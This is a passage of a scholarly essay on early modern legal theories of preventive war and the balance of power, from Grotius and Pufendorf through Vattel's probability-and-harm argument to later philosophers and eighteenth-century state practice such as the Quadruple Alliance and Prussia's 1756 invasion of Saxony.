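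Gentili and Grotius both cite Cicero's observation that people who deliberately injure others often do so out of fear. Gentili uses it to show that even an offensive war has a defensive side. Grotius takes it as a warning about acting on fear, and adds a line from Livy about men who make themselves terrifying to others to guard against their own fears. Gentili's rule allows a state to attack a neighbour because it fears that neighbour. But the neighbour, on learning this, has grounds to fear the state and strike first, so the rule creates some of the danger it is meant to remove.

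Grotius's rule also has a drawback, which Gentili had already pointed out when he argued that it is better to keep people from acquiring too much power than to look for a remedy once they have it. A patient king who hides his intentions can grow until nobody is able to resist him, and the republic will become morally certain of those intentions only when it is too late. Grotius knew this and accepted the risk so that fear alone would not entitle anyone to go to war. Under his rule, the republic may build forts, recruit soldiers and find allies, and it may attack if it intercepts the king's orders for an invasion.

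Grotius was less strict about other causes of war. An essay from the Hoover Institution notes that the philosopher Michael Walzer credits him with bringing just war theory into international law, while another philosopher, Richard Tuck, calls him an enthusiast for war around the globe. His treatment of punishment helps explain the disagreement. The historian Peter Schröder notes in a chapter of *The Law of Nations and Natural Law 1625–1800* (ed. Zurbuchen, 2019) that Grotius allowed sovereigns to punish grave violations of natural law even when they were not the victims. A ruler who could not justify war by fear of a strong neighbour might therefore try to justify it as punishment for a crime the neighbour had committed.

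### Pufendorf and Burlamaqui

Samuel Pufendorf, the German jurist and historian, rejected that argument. He held that punishment requires a superior with authority to inflict it, and that sovereign states have no superior. In *On war and peace*, book II, chapter 16 of *On the Duty of Man and Citizen* (1673), he reduces the just causes of war to protecting life and property against unjust attack, collecting what others owe but refuse to give, and obtaining reparation for a wrong with some assurance for the future. In section 4 he lists unjust causes that have a plausible pretext, beginning with fear of a neighbour's wealth and power and including the desire for better land.

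Pufendorf also thought prudence should restrain war. Even a state with a just cause should not strike first unless it has a safe opportunity and can easily bear the war. While the right or the facts are in doubt, it should try talks, an arbitrator or even drawing lots. The republic in the invented case has no claim to put to an arbitrator, because the king owes it nothing. But it can train its citizens in arms, which Pufendorf thought a duty of sovereigns because peace between states is always somewhat precarious.

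Pufendorf's emphasis is different in his historical writing, where, as Schröder shows, he judged policy by the interest of each state. He warned that a prince may pursue an "imaginary interest" that he cannot achieve without injuring many others, who are then obliged to resist with all their power. He thought the pursuit of universal monarchy could set the whole world on fire. So the republic would do well to study the king's past and ask which interest he is following. If it is an imaginary one, Pufendorf expects other states to resist, but this is a judgement about their interests and does not add to his list of just causes for war.

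Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who taught law in Geneva, gives the clearest form of the restrictive test in his *Principles of Politic Law*, published posthumously in 1751 (part IV, chapter 2, "Of the causes of war", paragraph XI). Fear of a neighbour's growing power, he argues, is not a sufficient reason for war. A state may prepare its defences and try, without wronging the neighbour, to obtain a real guarantee that he will attempt nothing against it. It may resort to hostilities only when they are necessary, and they are not necessary until the state is morally certain that the neighbour has "not only the power, but also the inclination" to attack. It may not declare war just because the neighbour orders citadels or fortifications that he might one day use against it.

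Burlamaqui's reasoning covers an army as well as a fortress, although an army is the more obvious threat because it can march. Both are evidence of power, and neither shows what the king wants. The republic may ask him for a pledge, such as a promise with hostages or a border town held by a third party, but Burlamaqui does not say that it may attack if the king refuses. In paragraph XII he adds that usefulness does not give the same right as necessity, so a state may not seize a place merely because it would cover its frontier well. Under this rule, the republic may not take even the smaller step of occupying one pass or river crossing in the new province for that reason.

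The republic would find it hard to become certain of the king's inclination, for a reason Burlamaqui himself gives. Two paragraphs before the test, he discusses rulers who have good legal grounds for a war but fight for glory or territory. He says it is hard to convict them because motives are generally "impenetrable" and most princes take great care to conceal them. If so, a prince who means to attack will conceal that intention too, and his neighbours will usually meet the test only when his preparations reveal it. In practice, Burlamaqui's test comes close to allowing only pre-emptive war.

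### Heineccius and Schmauss

These writers treated the question as one of natural law and, apart from Gentili, hardly used the language of balance. Natural law and the language of balance came together in the German universities, but less closely than one might expect. In 1716, three years after Utrecht, Nicolaus Gundling of Halle published an essay whose title is the question whether one may draw the sword because of the growing power of one's neighbours. Gundling also thought that students should learn the recent history of Europe's states, and complained that academics regarded the subject as a strange Indian animal. Schröder also discusses two other jurists from the Halle circle, Johann Gottlieb Heineccius and Johann Jacob Schmauss, who took up different parts of this inheritance.

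Heineccius stayed with natural law, and in his *Elementa juris naturae et gentium* (1738) he held that the right of self-defence begins the moment someone "shews a hostile disposition" towards us and lasts until we are absolutely secure. This condition for starting a war is less strict than that of Grotius, who demanded a full intention to injure. The king has not shown a hostile disposition by recruiting soldiers and accepting an inheritance, but an angry letter from him might be enough. The limit on how long the right lasts is even looser, because Grotius thought that absolute security was never to be had, so the right might never expire.

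Heineccius agreed with Pufendorf that one nation cannot punish another. He also believed that natural law was founded on love and could bind Turks, Japanese and Chinese as well as Christians, even though none of them would accept the others' scriptures as authoritative. Yet he left each state to protect itself, and according to Schröder he seems to have had no interest in the balance of power. His work offers little help in judging when one state's growth endangers the others.

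Schmauss, who taught at Göttingen, devoted the first part of his *Einleitung zu der Staats-Wissenschafft* (Introduction to Political Science, 1741) to a history of the balance of power in Europe up to the eve of the wars of the 1740s. He collected treaties and explained them for students and statesmen, because he believed that treaties kept the peace and that rival readings of them could start wars. But he said that the maxims governments act on are found only in their interests, not in natural law or the law of nations, and he argued that the balance protected the real interest of every European state.

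So Schmauss would ask the republic which treaties covered the province, and whether the king's gaining it upset the long contest between Austria and France. If it did, other powers would have an interest in helping. This is a reason for an alliance, and perhaps for a war, but only a political one. His colleague Ludwig Martin Kahle went further and claimed that justice between states rested on the balance of power. Neither man was a detached observer, since both worked at Göttingen in Hanover, whose elector was also George II of Great Britain. Schmauss described Britain as the only power able to protect Europe's liberty.

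Schröder concludes that Heineccius and Schmauss show the limits of natural law as an effective way of regulating relations between states. Heineccius dealt little with power in his theory of law, while Schmauss deliberately separated his account of power from law. A lawyer who wanted to call the balance of power a legal rule still had to explain how relations of power could create law.

### Wolff's concession

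Of the jurists before Vattel, Christian Wolff, another Halle professor, came closest to an explanation. Vattel at first intended only to make Wolff's system readable. He complained that nobody could understand Wolff's treatise on the law of nations without first studying the sixteen or seventeen quarto volumes that preceded it, as Pärtel Piirimäe recounts in another chapter of Zurbuchen's volume.

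In chapter 6 of that treatise, the *Jus gentium* (1749), on the right of war, Wolff defines an equilibrium among nations as a condition in which the strength of the most powerful nation, or of several acting together, is matched by the combined strength of the others. This is much the same idea as the duke of Berry's in 1712. Wolff thought an equilibrium useful for the common security but held, with Grotius, that neither fear of a neighbour's growing power nor the wish to preserve the equilibrium is by itself a just cause of war.

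Wolff then made a partial exception for a nation that is manifestly planning to subject others to its rule. The others should protect themselves through alliances, and the slightest wrong on its part entitles them to break its power by force. Wolff still required an injury before anyone could fight, but he let the neighbour's plans determine how much force the injury would justify. A small offence could therefore justify war against a dangerous state but not against a harmless one.

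Wolff gives the republic in the invented case no right to attack. But if the king has openly talked of ruling the whole region and his customs officers then unlawfully seize a merchant's cargo, the republic and its allies may go to war to reduce his power, even if the cargo is worth very little. Neighbours with a long common border commit small wrongs against each other every year, so a state that wants a pretext will soon have one. Almost the only protection against this is Wolff's word "manifestly", and he provides no court to decide when a plan is manifest. Vattel built his own answer on this combination of a large threat and a small injury.

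### What a treatise is evidence of

Most of these writers deny that fear alone justifies war, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Burlamaqui repeats Grotius's test in almost the same words, and Pufendorf and Heineccius both worked from Grotius's book even where they disagreed with it. The four therefore represent one long-lived line of argument rather than four independent accounts of what European governments believed.

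The books reached people who would later govern. Natural law was a university subject across Europe, and Zurbuchen describes an academy for young noblemen at Erlangen where the future servants of German princes studied it. A minister with that education knew which reasons for war would sound respectable and which would sound like robbery. Treatises are therefore good evidence of what a government could argue in public and what objections it could expect.

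The jurists' works also contain some evidence about practice, which is most useful where the writer disapproved of that practice. Grotius conceded that governments do consider a neighbour's growing power when they decide on war, and Pufendorf's list of pretexts would make little sense if rulers never cited fear. Both are believable on this point because neither wanted to help Gentili's case. But their remarks show only that rulers had such fears and sometimes used them as excuses. To show that states accepted a right to attack out of fear, one would need an example of a government conceding, with nothing to gain from it, that a frightened neighbour had attacked lawfully.

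## Vattel's argument for acting before an attack

Emer de Vattel gave states that feared an attack more freedom to act first than Grotius had, but he kept the principle that only an injury justifies war. He came from Neuchâtel, a Swiss principality under the kings of Prussia, and studied natural law in Geneva with Burlamaqui. He failed to find a diplomatic post at the Prussian court and entered the service of Saxony instead (Kapossy and Whatmore, *Vattel*, 2008). His treatise was published in Neuchâtel at the end of 1757, although the title page gives London and 1758. By then Prussian troops had occupied Saxony for more than a year, and Frederick II of Prussia maintained that he had only forestalled his enemies.

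In February 1758 Vattel told Count Brühl, Saxony's first minister, that his book proved Saxony's complaints legitimate, and that all powers had a duty to unite and punish a ruler who introduced such practices. One passage closely fits the case of Saxony, which had disarmed and even let the Prussians march through. Vattel wrote that if states could march into a neighbour's country when it had not threatened them, and without first seeking redress, everyone would have to stay armed even in peacetime. Yet a few pages earlier he had set out a right to act before an attack, which a lawyer for Prussia could have quoted.

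### Power and will

Vattel makes this argument in chapter 3 of book III, *Of War*. He separates justificatory reasons, which give a state a right to fight, from the motives that make fighting useful. Only an injury gives a state that right, but the injury may be "either already done or threatened" (section 26). Grotius could have accepted this, so he and Vattel disagree over what counts as a threat.

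In section 42 Vattel asks whether a state may make war on a neighbour because it fears that the neighbour will one day crush it. He finds the question difficult, though he says most politicians do not. A ruler who gains provinces by inheritance, or strengthens his state by governing it well, wrongs nobody. But dominant powers seldom leave their neighbours alone once they can oppress them with impunity, and a state that waits for proof may no longer be able to defend itself.

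Vattel answers half of the question in section 43, where he says that an increase of power "alone and of itself" gives nobody a right to take up arms. A government might object that the safety of the people is the supreme law. Vattel replies that some means are unlawful because all nations would suffer if everyone used them, and the safety of the people cannot justify those means. The republic in the invented case therefore cannot attack merely because the king has a larger army and a new province.

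The other half of Vattel's argument, in section 44, is that power threatens an injury only when the will to oppress accompanies it. The two do not always go together, but they coincide so often that Vattel lets the neighbours treat "the first appearances" of ill will as sufficient proof. A state becomes suspect once it has given proofs of injustice, rapacity, pride, ambition or a thirst for rule. Vattel thus asked for much less proof than his teacher Burlamaqui, who had demanded moral certainty about a neighbour's intentions.

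Some of the traits Vattel lists are easier to verify than others. Other governments can check whether a state has committed acts of injustice or rapacity, such as seizing a town or breaking a treaty, but pride may appear only in an ambassador's manners.

When a suspect state is about to make a formidable gain in power, Vattel allows its neighbours to demand securities, such as pledges or fortresses. They may stop it by force only if it hesitates, a step Burlamaqui had not endorsed.

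A refusal is weaker evidence of a king's ambition when his neighbours ask for more, and Vattel sets no limit on what they may ask. Suppose the republic thinks there is a 5% chance that the king means to conquer it, and asks him to let a neutral observer visit his camps. Perhaps nine in ten ambitious kings would refuse, but only one in twenty harmless ones. A refusal then raises the probability from 5% to almost 50%. Now suppose the republic asks for his main frontier fortress instead. Ambitious kings refuse as often as before, but six in ten harmless kings also refuse, for fear of being left defenceless. This refusal raises the probability from 5% to only about 7%. Vattel treats both refusals alike, so a state that wants a war can justify it by asking for too much.

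### Probability times harm

Vattel then explains why a state may act without certainty. People have to rely on probabilities in most of what they do, and the probabilities deserve more attention as the stakes rise. Borrowing a term from geometry, he writes that the right to obviate a danger is "in a compound ratio" of the probability of the evil and its greatness. A compound ratio is a product, so if p is the probability that the neighbour will do the harm and H is the size of the harm, the strength of the right is proportional to p × H.

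If losing independence counts as 100 and losing some fishing grounds as 2, a 60% risk of losing the fishing grounds comes to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and a 5% risk of losing independence comes to 0.05 × 100 = 5. The state's right to act is therefore about four times as strong against the threat to its independence, even though that threat is much less likely. Vattel reaches the same result without numbers. If the loss would be slight, a state can safely wait until it is certain of the threat, but if its survival is at stake, its precautions "cannot be extended too far".

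Vattel does not say how large the product has to be before a state may fight. The republic may go to war over the 5% risk if the threshold is 4, but not if it is 6. The product also leaves out what the war would achieve and what harm it would do. Suppose a war would cut the risk of conquest from 5% to 3% but cause the republic a loss of 4. Its expected loss from conquest would fall by only 2, from 5 to 3, so the war would leave it worse off. Vattel could answer that this is a question of motives, and that a prudent ruler with a right to fight may still decide against it. But the king's subjects, who may have done nothing wrong, would suffer too, and the formula does not count their losses.

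A greater difficulty is that, with a large enough H, a state could justify a war against almost anyone. Suppose a minister argues that the king threatens the liberty of all Europe, and puts the harm at 100,000. A probability of one in ten thousand gives a product of 10, twice the figure for the 5% risk of conquest. If the true probability is one in a hundred thousand, the product is only 1. No government can tell these two probabilities apart, yet the right is ten times as strong in the first case.

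Some of Vattel's other conditions work against this. The most important is the requirement of bad conduct, provided it is a separate test that the neighbour's behaviour must meet before anyone multiplies p by H. That is the better reading. If bad conduct were just one of the things that raise p, great power would raise p too, since Vattel thinks power and the will to oppress usually go together. With a large H, the growth of a blameless state could then justify war, which Vattel rules out in section 43. Under the separate test, the republic has no right to attack a king with a clean record, however much it stands to lose.

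The demand for securities gives a harmless neighbour a chance to clear itself, although an excessive demand defeats the purpose. Vattel also holds that force is lawful only when nothing else will work, and in book II he warns against attacking on "vague and uncertain suspicions". These conditions protect a state that has behaved well, but give much less protection to one that long ago fought a war of conquest or had an arrogant king. "First appearances" are then enough, and H determines how seriously its neighbours may take them.

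### The musket, the union and the Spanish throne

Vattel argues that waiting for certainty can be absurd. He imagines a stranger in a forest who aims a musket at him. Vattel cannot be sure that the stranger means to kill him, but nobody would expect him to wait for the man to fire before defending himself.

The example shows that a person may act on a presumption, but it is much closer to Grotius's attacker who grabs a weapon than to a growing state. The stranger in the forest has already aimed, and within a second the victim will be dead or safe. A growing power is more like a stranger who has bought a better musket and has a reputation for quarrelling. One might avoid him or travel with friends, but few people would think it right to shoot him. In the terms used for wars, the man in the forest acts pre-emptively, while most of what Vattel wants to justify is preventive. Vattel's own procedure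 of asking for securities does not fit the example either, because the man has no time to ask.

His political example is a union of states. Vattel thinks that if Charles II of Spain had left his throne to Louis XIV himself and not to Louis's grandson, accepting this would have delivered Europe into servitude, or at least put it in great danger. He then considers the objection that two independent nations may unite if they like. He answers that they may, provided that they mean no harm to others. But if each can already govern, support and defend itself, he thinks it reasonable to presume that they are uniting to dominate their neighbours.

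Vattel went well beyond Utrecht by turning a ban on one named union into a presumption against any union of self-sufficient states. The presumption does not apply to weak states that join together for protection, as the Swiss cantons had. But strong states also unite for reasons other than dominating their neighbours. In 1707 the English government wanted a union with Scotland mainly to secure the Protestant succession, and many Scots wanted access to English trade. Vattel gives no test for deciding between the arguments that could have been made about this union. A French lawyer could have argued that Scotland had governed itself for centuries, so the two kingdoms must be planning to domineer over others, and an English lawyer would have replied that Scotland could no longer defend itself alone.

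At the end of section 44, Vattel turns from the imagined will to the real one. The main rulers of Europe feared Louis so much that they would not let even a French prince sit on the Spanish throne, although Spain had invited him. Philip became king in spite of them, and Vattel writes that it later appeared that "their policy was too suspicious". This judgment would have mattered to his readers. Dhondt (2015), in *History in Legal Doctrine*, describes how the War of the Spanish Succession overshadowed diplomacy for almost three decades, until general war returned in 1740.

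Vattel thinks the one real war he discusses in this section rested on a misjudgement. He does not call it unjust, and his rule does not require him to, because the allies had to judge the risk as it looked in 1701. But Louis was a very clear case of pride and ambition, and governments that knew him well still overestimated the danger, so governments with weaker evidence will make this mistake more often.

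Vattel may have been too confident in hindsight. Philip gave up his claim to France as a condition of ending the war, and nobody knows what he and Louis would have done if the allies had not fought. France and Spain remained separate after 1713, but this is only weak evidence that they would have done so without the war.

### The smallest injustice

Vattel calls the case in section 45 easier to prove. If the formidable power commits "the least injustice" against anyone, all the others may join the victim and reduce that power until it can no longer oppress its neighbours so easily. Vattel no longer needs to estimate a probability, because someone has suffered an injury. Wolff had already said much the same about a state with manifest plans of conquest.

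Vattel reassures politicians who fear that justice would keep them from acting. He says a state hardly ever gains much power without giving others just cause for complaint, so watchful neighbours will always get a chance to act. He thinks Europe missed such a chance when it failed to help the French contest the Emperor Charles V's seizure of Milan.

In practice this may be the widest permission in the chapter, and it is hard to reconcile with section 32, where Vattel condemns rulers who use a true but trivial grievance to cover their ambition. His example is Peter the Great, who complained before attacking Sweden that he had not received enough honours when he passed through Riga. But if Sweden had been a formidable and ambitious power, even a small wrong would have allowed all its neighbours to attack it together.

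Vattel might say that the small wrong matters because it reveals the larger plan, but a ruler looking for a pretext would say the same. The permission doesn't cover every quarrel because it applies only against a formidable power with bad intentions. However, the states that want to attack a power decide whether it meets that condition.

### Alliances and the equilibrium

A powerful state may give nobody cause for complaint. Its neighbours then cannot lawfully fight it, but in section 46 Vattel allows them other means that are "at all times lawful". The best is a confederacy of weaker rulers who together can match the strong one. They may also give each other trade advantages and refuse them to him, which makes them richer and him poorer. He has no right to complain, because every ruler is free to grant favours as he pleases. None of this requires proof of bad intentions, so the republic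 may seek allies and close its markets to the king's merchants on the day he inherits his province.

Vattel does not introduce the balance of power until section 47. He says that resident ambassadors and constant negotiation have turned Europe from a heap of separate pieces into a kind of republic, whose members unite to maintain order and liberty. This gave rise to the idea of an equilibrium, an arrangement in which no one ruler can "absolutely" predominate and "prescribe laws to the others". He must mean "republic" loosely, since his preface rejects Wolff's theory that nations form a great republic with its own civil law, because no authority exists that could command them all.

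In section 48 Vattel considers a plan, attributed to Henry IV of France, to make the states roughly equal in strength. He argues that it could not be carried out without injustice and violence, and that trade, industry and inheritance would soon undo the equality. He considers confederacies simpler and fairer. The smaller states join the weaker side against the strongest power, which had long been Austria and was France by the time he wrote. He says England has "the glory of holding the political balance" and will deserve praise as long as it uses only alliances and other lawful methods.

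Vattel writes that England's rich commerce and formidable fleets alarm nobody because the nation "seems cured of the rage for conquest". His example shows how much a judgement about a nation's intentions can depend on who makes it. When the book appeared, Britain was fighting France in North America, India and the Caribbean, and few French readers can have shared his confidence. Kapossy and Whatmore describe him as taking Britain's side in its rivalry with France, partly because he thought a British balance would protect small states such as the Swiss republics.

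Vattel admits in section 49 that alliances often fail because great powers dazzle or bribe princes who should oppose them. He concludes that the other nations should take the first chance to weaken a ruler who destroys the equilibrium, when they can do so justly. Above all, they should stop him from growing more powerful through war. They may help his victim if his war is unjust. If it is just, they may mediate and have the weaker side offer him fair terms, because a just cause entitles him to compensation but rarely to his enemy's whole country.

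Vattel adds that if a formidable ruler "certainly" has designs of conquest, and shows them by his preparations, the others may attack first. If they win, they may reduce a power that is "too contrary to the equilibrium". Their cause for war is thus still the threatened injury, not the balance of power. The balance helps decide what they may do with a victory, so a defeated king could lose more than he had taken.

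The word "certainly" is much stricter than the "first appearances" of section 44. Vattel also uses two standards that fall between them, a "reasonable presumption" and a presumption almost as good as certainty, so a government could quote whichever phrase suited it.

### A neighbour who arms

Section 50 comes closest to the invented case. A neighbour builds fortresses on the frontier, fits out a fleet, raises troops and fills his magazines during a profound peace. Vattel says the right response depends largely on the neighbour's character. Other states should first ask him to explain himself, as European governments usually did. If they have good reason to doubt his sincerity, they may require securities, and if he refuses, they may justly strike first. If he has never acted treacherously, and especially if they have no dispute with him, they should accept his word and take sensible precautions.

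The king in the invented case has already explained why he needs more troops. If his record is clean, the republic must accept his explanation and look to its own defences. If he broke a truce ten years ago, it may ask for a security, and may attack if he refuses. A king's record can therefore change what his neighbour may do to him, even when the army, the province and the explanation are the same. Grotius had not let a bad reputation lower the standard of proof in this way.

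Vattel recognised that a state had to keep a large army if its neighbour did, even if it trusted the neighbour's word. An honest king may later quarrel with a neighbouring republic, which cannot meet his trained army with raw recruits. Vattel laments what these armies take from farming and population. He recalls fondly that in the previous century peace treaties usually obliged both sides to disband their troops, and neighbours formed leagues to make a prince disarm if he kept too many. He wonders why anyone gave up such a good custom. An agreement to disarm is also easier to apply than a judgement of character, because regiments can be counted.

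### Each state as its own judge

Under Vattel's rule that each nation judges its own duty, the frightened state decides whether a neighbour is ambitious, whether a security is adequate and how large p and H are. The rule follows from the equality of nations. Vattel argues in the Preliminaries that nations live together as free persons and that strength makes no difference to their rights, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. If others could overrule a nation's judgement, it would no longer be independent.

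Vattel says in section 39 that war cannot be just on both sides, because two contrary claims cannot both be true. Under the necessary law, a ruler who attacks without cause is guilty before God and his conscience, and owes compensation for whatever he has destroyed.

The voluntary law, which rests on presumed consent, instead requires nations to treat a regular war as just on both sides "as to its effects". Whatever one side may lawfully do in the fighting, the other may do too, and conquests are equally valid whoever makes them. In chapter 12 of *Of War*, Vattel defends this rule by describing what would happen if each side could treat the other as a criminal. Each would claim all the rights of war for itself and call its enemy a robber. The fighting would become bloodier and harder to end, neutrals would have to join in, and nobody could be sure of owning anything captured in a war.

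*War and the use of force in old regime Europe* traces this pairing of just war with formal war back to Grotius and finds that it reached its full explanatory force in Vattel. The pairing suited diplomats, who could keep arguing about whose cause was just while both armies followed the same rules.

Together, these two kinds of law leave each state to judge for itself whether it may act early. If the republic misjudges a harmless king, attacks him and takes his province, Vattel says it has done wrong. But as long as it fought a regular war, the province is legally as much its own as if the king had really been plotting. The king may also lawfully fight back. Gentili had reached a similar result, with the winner keeping the land, by arguing that both sides can usually claim to be in the right, whereas Vattel insists that only one of them is.

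Vattel sets some limits. Other states may judge the war for themselves and help whichever side they think is right, so a government that attacks on a flimsy suspicion may face a coalition. A war without even an apparent cause is mere plunder. The attacker must also declare war before opening hostilities, but Vattel lets him wait until his troops have crossed the frontier and taken up a good position, so a ruler who wants to strike first loses little by declaring war.

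### Vattel's reputation

Vattel's *Droit des gens* went through more than twenty French editions within a century, along with ten British and twelve American ones, according to *The Legacy of Vattel's Droit des gens* (Stapelbroek and Trampus, 2019). In *Vattel and the Seven Years' War*, Stapelbroek (2021) notes that the book spread much more widely after the enlarged edition of 1773, which appeared after Vattel's death. By then many readers were using it as a guide to trade and reform in small states and had little interest in when to attack a rival.

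Immanuel Kant grouped Vattel with the "sorry comforters", jurists whose principles governments quote to justify wars but never to stop them. Later critics portrayed him as an apologist for war. In 1918 the Dutch lawyer Cornelis van Vollenhoven used "Vattelian" law to name what had gone wrong with international law before the First World War. On this view, Vattel made preventive war respectable by basing a right to it on the balance of power.

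Boisen (2021), in *Vattel, the Balance of Power, and the Moral Justification of War*, comes close to the opposite view. She finds that the balance "hardly figures at all" in Vattel's book, although he recognised it as an important part of European policy. She argues that a balance may keep the peace but can also provide a powerful justification for preventive war, and that anyone who fights to preserve it has accepted war as an ordinary tool of policy. She concludes that Vattel doubted whether the balance could reliably limit war.

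Boisen is right that the equilibrium has a small place in Vattel's treatise. It takes up three short sections of a work in four books, and Vattel's main advice on preserving it is to form alliances. But this does not undermine the preventive right, which rests on a nation's right to its own security and not on the equilibrium. The preventive right appears in section 44, three sections before Vattel defines the equilibrium, and no part of it relies on sections 47 and 48.

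Vattel asserted a right to preventive war under certain conditions, but Gentili and Bacon had both defended such wars long before him. He added a procedure and a way of weighing risks, and joined these to the principle that had led Grotius to reject Gentili. Stapelbroek and Trampus hesitate to call Vattel a balance-of-power thinker, and argue that the ways people used his book shaped international law as much as its contents did. They also mention the historian Ian Hunter in connection with the idea that Vattel was deliberately ambiguous, which would explain his shifting standards of proof. A simpler explanation is that he wrote some sentences to reassure moralists and others to reassure ministers.

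### Later philosophers on preventive war

Vattel's remark that the allies had been too suspicious troubled the American philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer asks how many of the British soldiers who crossed to the continent with the duke of Marlborough ever returned, and whether anyone bothered to count. He argues that people do not want to fight until someone threatens them, because only then can they fight rightly, and calls this a matter of "moral security". Soldiers who kill in a preventive war may learn afterwards that no threat existed.

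Walzer would let a state strike first when an enemy has shown an intent to injure, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. He thinks Israel met this test in 1967. The musket in the forest would also meet it, but Louis's pride and the king's new province would not.

A defender of Vattel could reply that Walzer's test favours large countries. A small state may survive only if it acts before its enemy's preparations are complete, and Vattel, who was Swiss, had small states in mind. The reply has some merit, but the war Vattel knew best began with an attack on Saxony, which was itself small and weak.

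In *Preventive war is wrong*, written during the June 2025 attacks on Iran, the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse (2025) object to the structure of the argument. They return to Grotius's warning that the fear of being wronged is itself a strong motive for wrongdoing. In the version that the National Catholic Reporter published, they argue that a state must have a just cause before it may consider strategic advantage, the chance of success and the balance of harm and benefit. Without a just cause, meeting the other conditions at best makes a wrong war somewhat less bad.

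This objection also applies to p × H. The size of a possible loss is a good reason to worry, and perhaps to arm, but it is not something the neighbour has done. Vattel separated reasons of right from motives of utility in section 25, but he seems to mix them again when he lets H strengthen the right. His best defence is that a threatened injury is a just cause and a threat is always a matter of probability, which explains why p belongs in the question of right. But it is harder to see why a neighbour who has given the same slight grounds for suspicion should become a lawful target because the suspicious state has more to lose.

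In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Gabriella Blum and David Luban (2015) accept that war involves weighing risks, but try to set limits on how states weigh them. They argue that states, like individual citizens, have to live with some danger from others. One of their principles is that a state should generally not give threats to its security more weight than risks from other sources. Suppose the republic has a 5% chance of losing 100 in a flood, and has decided that stronger dikes would cost too much. It cannot then treat a 5% chance of losing 100 to the king as intolerable. The principle would restrain a minister who inflates H only for foreign dangers, but not a government that is equally frightened of everything. The comparison is also limited because a king, unlike a river, may become bolder when he notices that nobody is resisting him.

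Beard, in *Risking aggression*, goes further and rejects preventive war altogether. He argues that it fails the test of proportionality and is inconsistent with the rights of political communities that just wars are supposed to defend. In his view, states may prepare for aggression but must accept some risk of suffering it if there is to be peace. His position is close to that of Grotius, but does not appeal to divine providence.

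Most of these arguments assume that it matters a great deal how soon an attack will come. Vergara disputes this in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*. He contends that pre-emption differs from prevention in how certain it is that the enemy will violate someone's rights, not in how soon. If the republic captures signed orders for an invasion in two years, its attack would count as pre-emptive even though no soldier has moved. On this account, Vattel described both kinds of war. A coalition that strikes a ruler who "certainly" plans conquest is pre-empting him, and one that relies on first appearances is fighting a preventive war. But a king can change his mind or die within two years, so even signed orders rarely make a distant attack certain.

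## Evidence from state practice, 1718 to 1791

When an eighteenth-century government used force, it usually published its reasons. These papers are good evidence of which arguments were considered respectable, though not of why governments fought. Whether the balance of power was itself a respectable reason was still debated. *Théorie de la guerre juste et balance du pouvoir en Europe* (Zurbuchen, 2009) describes a society in Lausanne that met on 5 January 1743 to discuss whether a state may make war on a neighbouring power to restore the equilibrium of Europe.

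Between 1718 and 1791, Spain, Saxony, Poland and Russia faced force or the threat of it from governments that spoke of the balance of power or of a future danger. The questions to ask about each case are who accused whom of what, who judged the accusation, and what followed.

### Spain, 1718 to 1720

Spain was the first to use force against the Utrecht settlement. In August 1717 it landed troops on Sardinia, which belonged to the emperor, and in July 1718 on Sicily, which Philip V had ceded to Savoy five years earlier. Philip could partly answer the charge of breaking the peace, because the emperor had never made peace with him and still claimed to be king of Spain. But the invasion of Sicily broke Philip's treaty with Savoy.

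Britain and France agreed terms with the emperor and then presented them to Spain. The Quadruple Alliance of August 1718 laid down the "established rule" against uniting the French and Spanish crowns and gave Philip three months to accept. He was to give up Sicily and Sardinia, and in return his son Charles would be heir to Parma and Tuscany. The emperor was to have Sicily. Savoy, which had been invaded and had attacked no one, was to receive only Sardinia, the poorer island.

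Nine days after the signing, a British fleet under Admiral Byng destroyed most of the Spanish fleet off Cape Passaro in Sicily. Britain had not declared war, and Philip's three months to accept the terms had hardly begun. The ministry could point to a treaty of 1716 in which George I had promised to help the emperor defend his possessions. Robert Walpole, then in opposition, accused the ministers of starting a war and then asking Parliament to adopt it. Britain declared war in December and France in January 1719. A French army invaded the Basque provinces, Philip dismissed his chief minister, Cardinal Alberoni, and in 1720 he accepted.

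The allies accused Spain of breaking treaties. They did not claim a right to attack it for growing stronger, although Spain had been building a new navy, which Byng's victory largely eliminated. Both the treaty argument and British self-interest thus favored action against Spain, and it is impossible to tell from the public documents which of them motivated the cabinet.

In *Balance of Power and Norm Hierarchy* (2015), the legal historian Frederik Dhondt uses diplomatic archives to study how the British and French governments argued in their letters to each other. He follows James Stanhope in London and Guillaume Dubois in Paris, who worked together to amend and enlarge the peace treaties of 1713 and 1714. According to a summary on ESCLH, the blog of the European Society for Comparative Legal History, his main finding is that when the diplomats wrote of the "balance of power" or the "tranquillity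 of Europe", they meant that treaty law prevailed over domestic law, including the most fundamental domestic law.

This ranking mattered most for royal succession. Under the old French rule that Torcy had defended in 1712, Philip was next in line after the boy king Louis XV, but the treaties put the duke of Orléans, regent of France and Dubois's master, next in line instead. George I also had reason to value treaties, because France had promised in one to recognise his succession. He owed his throne to an act of parliament that had passed over more than fifty Catholics with a better claim by birth.

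Dhondt's finding is convincing about what the phrase meant to these correspondents, but weaker evidence of what Europe as a whole accepted. The two rulers both depended on treaties, so they had an obvious reason to rank treaties first. Philip's ambassador in Paris, meanwhile, was plotting to remove Orléans from the regency.

Dhondt also argues that the legal framework the diplomats made "restricted the freedom of political action", a conclusion quoted in a review in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, *Frederik Dhondt, Balance of Power and Norm Hierarchy* (2017). The treatment of Spain supports him. After winning the war, the allies held Philip to roughly the terms they had offered before it. France gave back the Basque towns it had taken, and Charles kept his place as heir to Parma and Tuscany. Without written terms to refer to, the allies might have asked for more.

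### Prussia and Saxony, 1756

When Frederick II invaded Saxony in 1756, he blamed Austria. The London Gazette, the official newspaper of his only major ally, Britain, printed his declaration in French. It opens with the claim that the "unjust designs" of the court of Vienna had forced the king to forestall an enemy who refused every path to conciliation. According to an older German history, *Vom Ausbruche des Krieges im August 1756 bis zur Schlacht bei Kolin*, Frederick's ministers politely told the Saxon envoy in Berlin on 28 August that Vienna's conduct forced the king to march through Saxony into Bohemia. He would keep his troops under strict discipline and would not hinder Augustus III, the Saxon elector and king of Poland, who was about to travel to Poland for a meeting of its parliament.

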